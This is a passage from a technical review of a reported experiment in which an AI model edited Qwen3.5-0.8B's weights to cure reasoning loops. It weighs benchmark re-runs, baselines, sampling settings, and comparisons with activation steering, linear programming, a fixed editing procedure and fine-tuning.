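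Maier, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts the edited model, reports rebuilding that model from the logs and running its evaluation again. A rebuild checks whether the code in the logs produces the weights that achieved the score, which testing the released file can't do. Maier gives no figures for the re-run. Syed lists an earlier re-run of the edited model, possibly Maier's, that scored 51.0% on MATH-500 with 31.6% of answers at the token limit.

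On 3 November, the day after the post appeared, the GitHub user carlostoledo1891 opened issue 4, a public discussion thread, in the authors' log repository. The user first ran the original model with the authors' settings. Novaknown reports that the model scored 7.2% and that 93.1% of its answers reached the limit.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also edit Qwen, but needed the original model's score as a baseline. Kundu took the settings from the authors' evaluation code, which collects four answers to each MATH-500 problem. The original model scored 6.7%, and 93.3% of its answers reached the limit.

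The MATH-500 scores with thinking on and the authors' settings, including one from a replication by Jonathan Coletti that Novaknown describes, are as follows:

| Who ran the test | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| carlostoledo1891 (issue 4) | 7.2% | – |
| Coletti | 7.4% | 50.2% |
| Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% |
| Kundu | 6.7% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 8.35% | – |
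| Earlier re-run in Syed's list | – | 51.0% |
| Syed | – | 55.7% |

The original model's scores are all within two points of each other. The edited model's scores vary more, and the paper's figure is the lowest. Everyone used the same 500 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the differences, but randomness in sampling could. With four answers per problem, the standard error from sampling is at most √(0.25 / 2,000), or 1.1 points. With Syed's two answers per problem, it is at most 1.6 points. The difference between 48.1% and 55.7% is about four times the combined standard error, so sampling randomness is unlikely to explain it. The software or the grading probably differed.

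The grading rule alone can change the score by several points. Syed graded the last boxed answer even if the model never finished, and reported 55.7%. The same answers score 52.1% under a stricter rule that requires the model to finish. That 3.6-point drop is small compared with the edited model's gain of more than 40 points.

In his re-run, Kundu found that every MATH-500 answer the original model finished was correct. The edited model also finishes harder problems, and in Syed's test, 76.8% of the answers in which it completed its reasoning were correct.

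TabbyML provides a less formal check with different software. Its recordings show compressed copies of both models working on the same problems with the same random seed. The edited model gets out of loops that the original stays stuck in. TabbyML gives no benchmark score for the compressed copies.

### The original model with thinking off

To switch thinking off, the software puts an empty reasoning block at the start of Qwen's reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. It can still work through the problem step by step in that answer.

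In issue 4, carlostoledo1891 reported re-running the original model with thinking off, using Qwen's recommended settings for that mode and the same 32,768-token limit. According to Novaknown, it scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on the rule for counting correct answers. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers reached the limit, compared with about 1,860 under the authors' settings. carlostoledo1891 wrote that the original model with Qwen's settings performs about as well as the edited model does with the authors' settings.

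With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score with thinking off fell to 30.0%. If that figure and the 44.0% were counted by the same rule, nearly a third of the correct answers needed more than 8,000 tokens. The sampling settings also seem to matter. Syed got 41.0% with thinking off by always choosing the most probable token. Kundu ran a quick test on four easy problems at a temperature of 0.6. Half of the 256 answers were no longer than 513 tokens, and none reached the limit.

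Coletti tested both models in both modes, which separates the effect of the edit from the effect of thinking:

| MATH-500 score | Original model | Edited model | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 7.4% | 50.2% | +42.8 points |
| Thinking off | 45.8% | 43.6% | −2.2 points |

The edit raised the score only in thinking mode, where the original model loops. We would expect a general improvement in Qwen's mathematics to raise the score in both modes. Switching thinking off raised the original model's score by 38.4 points, almost as much as the edit did. Doing both gave no further benefit, as we would expect if both help mainly by stopping the loops.

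The comparison with thinking off doesn't rule out every improvement in reasoning, because the edit might help with long chains of thought but not with shorter answers. Syed suggests that the edit improves how the model reasons when it has 32,768 tokens, but also says that the edited model needs that many.

The 2.2-point loss with thinking off has a 95% confidence interval of −4.3 to −0.1 points, so it could be negligible. Coletti also measured losses of 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. Syed found a similar fall on MATH-500, from 41.0% to 37.2%, but the edited model gained 1.8 points on GSM8K and solved four more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. These results are fairly good evidence of a small loss on MATH-500, but not clear evidence of general damage.

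A small loss wouldn't be surprising, since the edit also acts on text without loops, where it might disturb useful reasoning. Anyone who downloads the edited model and leaves thinking off gets this loss without the benefit.

### What the remaining gap costs in tokens

In Coletti's test, the edited model scored 50.2% with thinking on, and the original scored 45.8% with thinking off. Novaknown gives no confidence interval for this 4.4-point difference. If each model answered each problem once, the standard error would be about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

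Other re-runs give different gaps. The range in issue 4, 44.0% to 51.7%, includes the authors' 48.1% for the edited model, so which model scores higher depends on how one counts. In Syed's tests, the edited model led by 11 points under the stricter rule, but Syed used different sampling settings for the two modes. The edited model probably has a small advantage when it can use all 32,768 tokens.

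That advantage takes many tokens. In Syed's test, the edited model used an average of 21,966 tokens per answer and got 52.1% correct, which is about 42,000 tokens per correct answer. If 93% of the original model's answers with thinking on run to 32,768 tokens, it uses at least 30,500 tokens per answer on average. At 7.9% correct, that is about 386,000 tokens per correct answer. The edit therefore reduced the tokens used per correct answer in thinking mode by a factor of about nine.

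None of these re-runs gives the average length of a MATH-500 answer with thinking off. At Coletti's score of 45.8%, the original model would have to use about 19,000 tokens per answer to match the edited model's tokens per correct answer. This is very unlikely, since most of the original's correct answers in issue 4 seem to have taken fewer than 8,000 tokens.

Syed's training data also suggests that the original model can solve many problems with few tokens. With thinking off, the model made four attempts at each of 7,498 problems from the MATH training set, using at most 1,536 tokens per attempt. Syed kept at most two correct answers per problem, 7,111 in total, so the model must have solved at least 3,556 problems, or 47%, at least once. Four attempts used at most 6,144 tokens, while half of the edited model's MATH-500 answers took more than about 23,000. A grader with the reference answers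 picked out the correct attempts, so these figures don't allow a direct comparison of accuracy.

None of these re-runs compares the edited model with the original model answering each problem several times and the most common answer being chosen. This method is a standard way to use extra tokens on hard problems, and it doesn't require reference answers. It would be a fair comparison if both models used the same number of tokens.

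Long answers also take more time per token. On the same type of graphics processor, Kundu's software produced 24,600 tokens per second with thinking off but only 8,000 with thinking on and the full limit. Evaluating the original model on all three benchmarks with thinking on took 6.8 hours and 166 million tokens, an average of about 29,000 tokens for each of 5,720 answers. Most of those tokens were spent on answers that never finished.

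The edited model loses its advantage when the token limit is lower. Syed calculated its scores at lower limits from the same long answers, counting only those that finished within each limit. This is valid because a limit doesn't affect the tokens before it. Under the strict rule, the edited model scored 6.7% with 4,000 tokens, 27.5% with 16,000 and 52.1% with the full 32,768. Its score with 16,000 tokens was slightly lower than the original model's score in issue 4 with thinking off and 8,000 tokens.

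### Keeping thinking on but sampling differently

Users can also leave thinking mode on and change how the software picks tokens. Maier pointed out on 5 November that the authors' post does not compare the edit with simpler remedies of this kind. The same day, Radar Digital reported in *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) that configuration changes recover much of the performance.

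The paper's evaluation used a temperature of 0.6. Novaknown writes that Qwen recommends 1.0 for thinking mode and reserves 0.6 for coding and image tasks, whereas Kundu describes 0.6 as the model card's setting for reasoning benchmarks. Both give 1.0 as the general setting for text. The evaluation also used a limit of 32,768 tokens instead of the 81,920 that Qwen suggests for hard competition problems.

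The temperature *T* affects loops because the software gives a token with score *z* a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose the model can only continue its loop or leave it, and the score for continuing is 3 higher. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds of continuing are exp(3/0.6), or about 148 to 1. At 1.0, they are exp(3), or about 20 to 1. With the same weights, the chance of leaving the loop at that token rises from 0.7% to 4.7%.

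Kundu had first planned to use the general setting. At a temperature of 1.0, with one answer per problem, the original model scored 19.6% on MATH-500, and 80.4% of its answers reached the limit. In a similar run at 0.6, it scored 7.8%, and 92.2% of its answers reached the limit. The recommended temperature of 1.0 more than doubled the score, but most answers still didn't finish.

Another setting, the presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer. The authors set it to 1.5. At a temperature of 0.6, this makes a new token exp(1.5/0.6), or about 12, times more likely relative to one that has already appeared. That sounds like a strong defence against repetition. But the penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or 500 times. After thousands of tokens, most of the digits and common words that the model needs to make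 progress have appeared too, so they get the same penalty as the words in the loop. (The authors left a related setting, the repetition penalty, at 1.0, which has no effect.)

Kundu also tested the original model with higher temperatures and penalties together. Because the software doesn't accept a presence penalty above 2, Kundu multiplied all the model's token scores by a constant *s* instead. With a penalty *p*, the quantity that determines a used token's probability becomes

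(*sz* − *p*) / *T* = (*z* − *p*/*s*) / (*T*/*s*)

so the result is the same as dividing both the temperature and the penalty by *s*. With *s* = 0.6, for instance, the authors' settings become a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty of 2.5. Kundu did this by changing 1,024 weights just before the model's output, but it is equivalent to a change in sampling. The original model's scores were:

| Temperature | Presence penalty | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
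|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| 0.88 | 2.21 | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 22.1% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 76.9% |

The best of these settings for each benchmark gives 38% of the gain the authors reported for Astra's edit on MATH-500, 58% on GSM8K and 73% on IFEval. Changing the sampling settings alone can therefore produce most of the IFEval gain. Sampling settings probably also explain most of the gap between the authors' IFEval score for the original model and the 44.0% in Qwen's model card, since Kundu got 45.8% at a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty of 2.5.

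On MATH-500, sampling helps much less than the edit or switching thinking off. Kundu found that the share of answers ending in repeated text fell from 89.7% with the authors' settings to 27.7% at the highest temperature. At that temperature, 76.9% of answers still reached the limit, so about half of all answers reached it without ending in repeated text. Kundu describes the model as rambling once the exact repetition stops. Astra's edit left only about a third of answers at the limit, so it must do more than add enough randomness to break up repeated sentences.

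Kundu didn't run Astra's edited model at a temperature of 1.0, so the gain at that setting is unknown. If the edited model still scored about 50%, the gain over Kundu's 19.6% would be about 30 points instead of 40. But the higher temperature could improve or worsen the edited model's answers.

None of these re-runs includes a score with a limit of 81,920 tokens either. At a temperature of 0.6, a higher limit would probably do little for the original model, since nearly all its unfinished answers end in repetition. It might help more at 1.0. On four easy problems at that temperature, Kundu found that 75% of answers reached a limit of 8,192 tokens but only 39% reached 32,768, so many of the longer answers eventually finished. The edited model would probably benefit as well, because its score was still rising steeply between 16,000 and 32,768 tokens. Qwen's recommended temperature would make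 the original model more competitive, though the edited model might well gain more from the recommended length.

### The authors' reply and the choice of baseline

Takehi and colleagues defend their choice of setting in the Q&A accompanying the post. They say they tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops" (quoted by Novaknown), and that turning thinking off raises the original model's score but "does not fix the weights".

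This is a good answer for a test of whether Astra can find and repair a fault. The fault has to appear in the test, and both models have to run with the same settings, so the original model with thinking on is the right baseline for measuring what the edit changed. The re-runs consistently show a gain of more than 40 points at the authors' settings.

Readers of the authors' summary may want to know whether the edited model solves more problems than the original can. To answer that, the original should run in the mode that suits it best. Novaknown criticizes the authors for switching on the mode Qwen warns about and measuring their fix against it, and for this question the criticism is fair. With thinking off, the original model comes within a few points of the edited one and probably uses far fewer tokens.

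Users who want thinking mode anyway need another baseline, the original model at Qwen's recommended temperature. The authors' choice of 0.6 is harder to defend in that comparison because it makes loops more common. Kundu switched from 1.0 to 0.6 to match the authors, noting that an edit against loops has less to fix at 1.0.

The edit could be most useful on tasks where turning thinking off is a poor substitute for it. The multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro may be one, since the original model scored higher on it with thinking on in Qwen's own tests. None of these re-runs tests Astra's edited model on that exam. MATH-500 is a less favourable case because turning thinking off already works so well there.

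## Whether known editing methods give the same result

Critics of the post mostly accept that the edit works at the authors' settings but dispute what kind of achievement it was. Takehi and colleagues write that leading language models can "natively" read and write weights, "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". The next day, two engineers replied that Astra had done ordinary research on Qwen. Other researchers then reproduced much of the gain with standard methods, though some relied more than others on what Astra had found.

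### What "native" means for Qwen

Takehi and colleagues contrast Astra with optimizers such as Adam, which turn gradients into weight changes by a short fixed rule. They predict that language models will soon optimize weights by reasoning about them. The prediction spread widely, and ZhiW reports that one tweet by the lead author had nearly 10 million views by mid-November.

Astra edited Qwen by writing programs that measured and changed its weights. It took in weights as it takes in text only with much smaller networks, although "natively" suggests that it did so with Qwen too. For Qwen, "native" can only mean that Astra's reasoning, and not an optimizer, decided what to change.

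Honnibal sorts the experiments by what Astra could use. These are some of them:

| Task | Weights in the network | Weights given as text | Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | yes | no | no | 4 of 4 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | yes | no | no | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Identify a text model's language and the parts that copy text | 7.2 million | no | yes | no | 3 of 3 correct |
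| Spot a sycophantic version of Google's Gemma 3 | 270 million | no | yes | no | failed |
| The same, with the model's attention patterns | 270 million | no | yes | yes | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics | 800 million | no | yes | yes | 7.9% to 48.1% |

The two Gemma rows are the most useful for judging the word "native". Astra couldn't tell from Gemma's weights which version was sycophantic, even though it could analyse them with any program it liked. It succeeded once it could run up to 16 texts through the model and see which words attended to which. This is only one task, but Astra also relied on running the model in the Qwen experiment, where it got the direction from eight short texts.

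Honnibal argues that using one technique both to write a small network from scratch and to improve a large one would imply a deep understanding of weights. Astra used different techniques, so success at one task is weak evidence about the other. Honnibal still gives Astra some credit, writing that models from a year or two ago would have failed at all these tasks.

Reading a small network may also be easier than it sounds. Goedecke used three lines of Python to add up how strongly the first layer of each game-playing network responds to each square of the grid. The resulting pictures show, for example, a paddle that moves along the bottom row in Breakout. The prompt also labelled the inputs, with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Astra did the equivalent arithmetic without Python, which Goedecke calls superhuman mental mathematics but not superhuman AI research. (A commenter on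 Hacker News objected that the pictures are not obvious to everyone.)

Other models can do this too. When Willison gave the same prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model that runs on a laptop, it recognized Breakout, Pong and a Pac-Man-style maze game, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. These results don't show whether Astra did something new with Qwen3.5-0.8B. That requires comparing its edit with the methods researchers already use on language models.

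### Activation steering and direction ablation

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, the software adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

new stream = old stream + c × d

If d is associated with looping, a negative c pushes the model away from looping. Researchers often find d by subtracting averages over contrasting texts, as Astra did. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues described steering by adding such vectors.

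Direction ablation removes a direction instead of adding a fixed amount of it. It can do this at every token while the model runs, or once in the weights. People also use it to stop models from refusing requests.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) cites ThinkEdit, a 2025 method that is particularly close to Astra's. Both edit weights along a direction to change how long a model reasons. ThinkEdit changes the output weights of attention heads along a direction that separates short reasoning from long. It aims to stop models from reasoning too little, whereas Qwen's problem is reasoning too much.

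### Rewriting the edit as steering

Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu, Tianhao Wang and Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego, the group behind ZhiW's post, argue that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering. We can derive this from the edit's formula in a few lines. Let h be the list of the 64 chosen neurons' activations at some token. Before the edit, these neurons add W_S h to the residual stream. After it, they add

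(W_S − a d(dᵀW_S)) h = W_S h − a (dᵀW_S h) d

The first term on the right is what the neurons wrote before the edit, and the second is a multiple of d. The number in brackets, dᵀW_S h, is the total amount the chosen neurons would have written along d. We calculate it by multiplying each neuron's overlap with d by its activation and adding up the results.

Suppose there are only two chosen neurons, with overlaps of 0.2 and 0.1 and activations of 1 and 3. Before the edit, their combined output along d is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. With Astra's strength of 6, the edit adds −3 times d, which changes their output along d to −2.5. At a token where both activations are half as large, the edit adds −1.5 times d. Adding these multiples of d while the model runs, without changing the weights, would give the same answers, apart from rounding.

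ZhiW's group calls the edit "context-dependent" steering because c changes in proportion to the activations, whereas in ordinary steering it is the same at every token. Barry also concludes that a steering vector has the same effect as the edit.

Before Astra's run, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, March 2026) showed that steering and weight changes are equivalent to first order, meaning approximately and for small changes. The paper used this to work out when steering can imitate fine-tuning. Astra's edit is a large change, but the equivalence is exact at the edited layer because the MLP output matrix only multiplies and adds.

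That exactness also limits what the derivation proves, because any change ΔW to an MLP output matrix, including one from fine-tuning, adds ΔW h to the residual stream. If this were enough to make a change steering instead of weight editing, hardly any change to these matrices would count as editing. The stronger argument for calling Astra's edit steering is that it uses only one direction per layer, which Astra found with the usual steering method. Astra wrote contrasting texts, subtracted their average activations, chose layers and tried several strengths. ZhiW's group describes this as the work of "a clever researcher" who combined existing steering techniques with synthetic data.

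The steering view also suggests an improvement. We can write the change to a whole matrix as

ΔW = d vᵀ

where v has one number for each of the layer's 3,584 neurons. At each token, the edit then pushes the stream by (v · h) × d, with h now covering all the neurons. ZhiW's group calls v the "sensing vector", since it determines how strongly the edit responds to the current activations. In Astra's version, the number for each chosen neuron is −6 times that neuron's overlap with d, and the other 3,520 numbers are zero.

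Astra thus had only a few choices about v. ZhiW's group kept the direction fixed and trained the sensing vector, and reports that this made the edit more effective. Astra's rule for setting the strengths was therefore good but not the best available. We can't tell from this comparison how well Astra could have done under its own conditions, because those ruled out training loops.

ZhiW's group found that short artificial texts worked better than Qwen's real answers. Using these texts seems to be the most original part of Astra's method, though contrasting pairs of texts are common in steering research.

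Treating d as the place where the model stores "looping" would be a mistake. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. The practice scores in Astra's run rose steadily between strengths 1 and 3, with no sign of an abrupt switch, but the effect of d at strength 6 could still differ in kind from its effect at strength 1. Hewitt recommends testing behaviour thoroughly instead of relying on what a direction is supposed to mean.

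### Barry's linear program

Astra spent about eight hours choosing neurons and a strength by trial and error. Barry noticed that this amounts to choosing v, which linear programming, a standard method from the 1940s, can do directly. Linear programming finds the numbers that make a total as small as possible while meeting a list of conditions. The total and the conditions can only involve adding those numbers and multiplying them by constants.

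Barry took answers from the original model and labelled some tokens as looping, because they came from deep inside a loop, and others as productive, because they came well before any loop began. A good v should give a strong push away from d at the looping tokens and almost no push at the productive ones:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₃₅₈₄| as small as possible, such that

v · h ≤ −δ at every looping token

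−ε ≤ v · h ≤ ε at every productive token

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance. In practice no v meets every condition, so the program allows violations but penalizes them.

In an invented example, neuron A has an activation of 2 at looping tokens and 0 at productive ones, while neuron B has an activation of 1 at both. Setting v to −0.5 for A and 0 for B gives a push of −1 at looping tokens and none at productive ones. The program picks A because getting the same push from B alone would take a value larger in magnitude, −1, and would push productive tokens just as hard as looping ones.

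Astra's ranking could have picked B, because it ordered neurons by how much they wrote along d on looping text. If A's overlap with d were 0.1 and B's were 0.3, B would come first, with 0.3 against 0.2. The ranking did not include what the neurons did during productive reasoning. Astra's formula also tied each neuron's number in v to its overlap with d, while Barry's program can set that number to any value.

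Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most of the numbers to exactly zero, so solving the problem determines the neurons as well as the amounts. Barry kept the eight neurons with the largest effect in each layer and solved the problem again for only those. That gives 8 × 1,024 × 2 = 16,384 weights, though slightly fewer differ in the saved files. A standard solver took over 20 minutes per solution, and a solver Barry wrote for graphics processors took about one minute.

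Barry tested two versions, one using the direction that Astra found and the other using the difference between the average looping and productive streams. To get that difference, Barry used a simple program to detect repetition in Qwen's own answers, with no language model involved.

| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
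| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the linear program matches Astra's edit while changing about one-eighth as many weights. The 0.8-point lead on MATH-500 is much too small to matter, because random sampling could easily produce a two-point difference between equally good edits.

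The version with Barry's own direction scores 1.5 to 3.1 points lower than Astra's edit on all three tests. It is probably a little weaker, but it still gives 93% of the gain on MATH-500. This suggests that the choice of artificial texts matters less than ZhiW's group found. This may be because the linear program adapts v to real loops whichever direction it is given, which could compensate for a poorer direction.

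Both versions still depend on Astra's findings. Barry used layers 15 and 19, which Astra had chosen, and already knew that changing the MLP output matrices along one direction would work. Someone without Astra's logs would have had more to try, though Hu and colleagues found useful edits in a different layer, so choosing exactly the right layers may not be essential. The solver's one minute also excludes the time Barry spent collecting and labeling answers and tuning the program's settings on 128 separate problems.

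A conventional algorithm could choose the neurons and the strength about as well as Astra did, and that choice was the longest part of Astra's search for the edit. This is the best evidence against the claim that Astra went well past conventional algorithms, at least for Qwen. Novaknown concludes that Astra's real contribution was to find the fault and that the fix was routine. That slightly overstates Astra's contribution, because Qwen's model card warned of the loops and Astra's prompt mentioned them. Astra found a direction and a place in the network where changing it would help.

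### An editing procedure without a language model

Yao goes further and asks whether weight-space programming needs a language model at all. The proposed alternative, Forward Weight-Space Programming, is a fixed procedure in four stages:

1. It measures the weight matrices for unusual values and records activations while the network runs on sample inputs.
2. It compares activations from good and bad behaviour to find where they differ most.
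3. It applies one or more standard repairs, such as clipping extreme weights, removing a direction, adjusting the scale of activations or recalculating an output layer with a formula.
4. It tests the edited network on separate examples and restores the old weights if the edit doesn't help enough or damages other abilities.

Yao tested the procedure on 13 networks, including Qwen3.5-0.8B, image classifiers and a model of fluid flow. The networks range from a control network with 50,000 weights to language models with 27 billion or more.

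For Qwen, Yao's procedure makes a different edit from Astra's. Most of the procedure's effect comes from changing the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One row of that matrix determines the score of the token that ends the reasoning. The procedure changes this row so that the score rises when the model is repeating itself, which makes the model more likely to stop thinking and answer.

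To find the right change, Yao averages the model's final internal state separately over three parts of eight practice answers: the early reasoning, the repetitive stretch and the text after the reasoning has ended. Yao then removes from the repetitive average anything it shares with the other two. For example, suppose the state has only two numbers and only the early reasoning needs protecting. If the early average is (5, 0) and the repetitive average is (3, 4), removing the shared part leaves (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). Adding 2 × (0, 1) to the row raises the end-of-reasoning score by 8 in the repetitive state and does not change it in the early one.

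Yao combines this with a small change to how the memory of earlier tokens builds up in Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the edited model also needs a second copy in which one row differs. The copy has 1,024 numbers for each of about 248,000 tokens, which adds roughly 254 million stored weights, a third of the language model's size.

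On a sample of 125 MATH-500 problems, the edit raised the score from 9.6% to 29.6%, or from 12 correct answers to 37. On 128 GSM8K problems, it raised the score from 14.1% to 52.3%. With MeZO, an existing method that estimates weight changes from random nudges, the MATH-500 score was 8.8%. When Yao calibrated the procedure for programming, the edit for this model failed the final check, so the programming scores didn't change.

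These gains are large, but they come from a different test. Yao limited answers to 1,408 tokens on MATH-500 and always took the most probable token. Under that limit, the larger Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights scored only 12.8% and 19.2% before editing. Many answers must have exceeded it, whether or not the model was looping. An edit that makes a model stop earlier is bound to look effective under such a limit.

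Yao's results for another model show how much this matters. On the full MATH-500, an edit of the same kind to a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights produced these scores:

| Token limit | Original | Edited | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 4.6% | 48.0% | +43.4 |
| about 2,000 | 21.4% | 66.8% | +45.4 |
| about 4,000 | 42.0% | 67.4% | +25.4 |
| about 8,000 | 60.0% | 66.2% | +6.2 |

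Most of the gain disappears as the token limit rises, because the original model then has enough tokens to finish. Qwen3.5-0.8B might keep more of its gain, since it still loops at 32,768 tokens, but we can't tell from Yao's figures how the edit would compare with Astra's at that limit.

Yao acknowledges that the edited DeepSeek model stops improving at about 67%. Budget forcing, which ends the model's reasoning at a set point and makes it answer, reached 80.2% at the longest limit without any edit. Yao's editing procedure is also sensitive to which practice answers it uses. In two of five attempts, each with a different set of eight answers, it calculated a change of zero, which the final check rejected.

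Another limit on this kind of editing is that, if a layer's inputs stay the same, changing its weights can only combine those inputs in new ways. Yao demonstrates this with an image task in which the answer depends on the combination of three separate patches. When the final layer of one network was edited, accuracy stayed at chance because no earlier layer had combined the patches. After the same kind of edit, a network whose earlier layers did combine them scored 100%.

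This fits Takehi and colleagues' remark that fixing loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". But Yao's proof doesn't apply directly to Astra's edit, because layers 15 and 19 are in the middle of the network and later layers can process the changed stream in new ways.

Yao also compares the procedure with language models that edit weights, but not with Astra. These were open Qwen models with 8 and 27 billion weights, and their task was to repair deliberately damaged networks. When the models wrote their own code, they had at most three turns, while Astra used 158. The 27-billion-weight model repaired a small network in four of five trials and an image model in three of five, while the procedure succeeded every time. When Yao gave the larger model the same ready-made repairs to choose from, it chose correctly in 6 of 18 trials, compared with 15 for the procedure.

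The results support using a fixed procedure when someone already knows what kinds of faults to expect. Yao supplied that knowledge by designing the repairs, including one for reasoning that goes on too long. According to the paper, leading models may still help form hypotheses about faults outside its list. It is unclear how much Astra formed hypotheses of this kind.

### Would a competent researcher have done the same?

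Goedecke thinks known editing methods would give the same result. He writes that he would have gathered looping and normal texts, taken the difference between their residual streams, measured how much each weight contributed to it and reduced the weights that contributed most. He calls Astra's method "exactly what a competent human researcher could have and would have done."

The software stops each answer at 32,768 tokens, and Qwen's loops begin before that point. He mistakenly writes that the loops began after 32,000 tokens and that Qwen therefore failed on any problem that needed more. Novaknown reports that 85 of the first 96 practice answers ran to the limit, although school mathematics problems seldom need anything like that much reasoning. Kundu's re-run found that about 90% of the original model's MATH-500 answers were already repeating themselves when they ended. Both models had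 the same limit, and the edit let more answers finish before reaching it.

The mistake doesn't affect Goedecke's argument about the method, which is persuasive for the first steps. It is also easier to defend the claim that a researcher could have found the edit than the claim that one would have. Goedecke wrote his plan after reading what Astra had done, and the plan stops at reducing the weights. In Astra's practice tests, removing everything the two layers wrote along d gave 33%, and the final 55% came from reversing it with a strength of 6. Yao's procedure tries strengths of only 0.8 to 1.15 when it removes a direction. A researcher who treated the problem as steering would probably have tried higher strengths, but one who followed the usual ablation procedure might have stopped too early.

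Astra didn't find a strong edit every time. With budgets of 10 and 25 passes, its edits scored 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500, and over 86% of answers still reached the token limit. Knowing the general recipe was evidently not enough in those runs. Barry's linear program might have helped by replacing much of the trial and error.

In their published replies, Takehi and colleagues defend the value of changing the weights. Their comment that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights" would also apply to steering done by software while the model runs. But it doesn't distinguish Astra's edit from Barry's or Yao's, which also change the weights permanently. Takehi and colleagues have a better defence in their definition of weight-space programming, which requires a language model to work out what parts of a network do and change the weights accordingly, without a training loop. A model can meet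 that definition using well-known techniques.

However, the definition doesn't support the comparison with humans. Testing that would require giving researchers the same prompt, tools and 50 passes before they had seen Astra's solution. The critics don't deny that Astra worked skilfully. Goedecke is "very impressed", but he compares weight editing to a language model writing machine code, which is remarkable even though programmers get better results by compiling source code. For the same reason, he thinks training is still the best way to change a model's weights.

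## How the edit compares with fine-tuning

Takehi and colleagues apparently didn't fine-tune Qwen3.5-0.8B for comparison with the edit. The summary of their post mentions trained networks only as rivals in the game experiments, where those networks were trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Franzen notes that the work does not establish any advantage over conventional training in speed, cost or effectiveness. Skianis and Likas (2026) believe their paper, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, is the first controlled comparison of weight-space programming with gradient methods, but their tests use other tasks and mostly other models.

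### Training on solutions and on rewards

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model finished texts, such as worked solutions, and raises the probability it assigns to each next token. The loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the solution, p₂ to the second, and so on. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, includes figures for this stage. The loss of the smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, fell from 1.10 to 0.80. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from exp(−1.10), or 33%, to exp(−0.80), or 45%.

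Training on concise solutions can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), a single training pass over 496 mathematical solutions made Qwen3-8B's reasoning shorter and less repetitive.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several answers to the same problem:

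advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Loops make this slow. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B writes 16 answers to each of about 7,500 MATH problems. If Qwen3.5-0.8B did the same in thinking mode, and each answer had a 9% chance of being correct, all 16 answers would be wrong on 22% of the problems. The real share would be higher because problems differ in difficulty. At about 30,000 tokens per answer, one pass over the problems would take 3.6 billion tokens, or about five days at the speed Kundu measured on one graphics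 processor.

Developers therefore have a reason to deal with loops before starting reinforcement learning, which was the purpose of the 496 solutions for Qwen3-8B. The reinforcement learning that followed ran for 300 updates, each with 256 answers of at most 4,096 tokens, so it used at most 315 million tokens. Astra's edit might be a useful first step too, since the edited model finishes many more answers that a program can reward.

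### Training only the token that starts a loop

Pipis and colleagues trace training against repetition to at least 2020, when other researchers introduced unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of repeated text. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a more selective method. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) finds the token that begins each loop in the model's own answers. It then trains the model to prefer other tokens that were already plausible at that position, and leaves the remaining probabilities mostly unchanged.

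Like Astra's edit, fine-tuning with FTPO can stop loops without teaching the model much mathematics. Pipis and colleagues explain loops with an example in which a model gives a 20% probability to restating a known fact and 16% to each of five possible next steps, only one of which is right. Suppose FTPO lowers the probability of the restatement to 5% and divides the difference evenly among the five steps. The model is then much less likely to repeat itself, but its chance of taking the correct step rises only from 16% to 19%.

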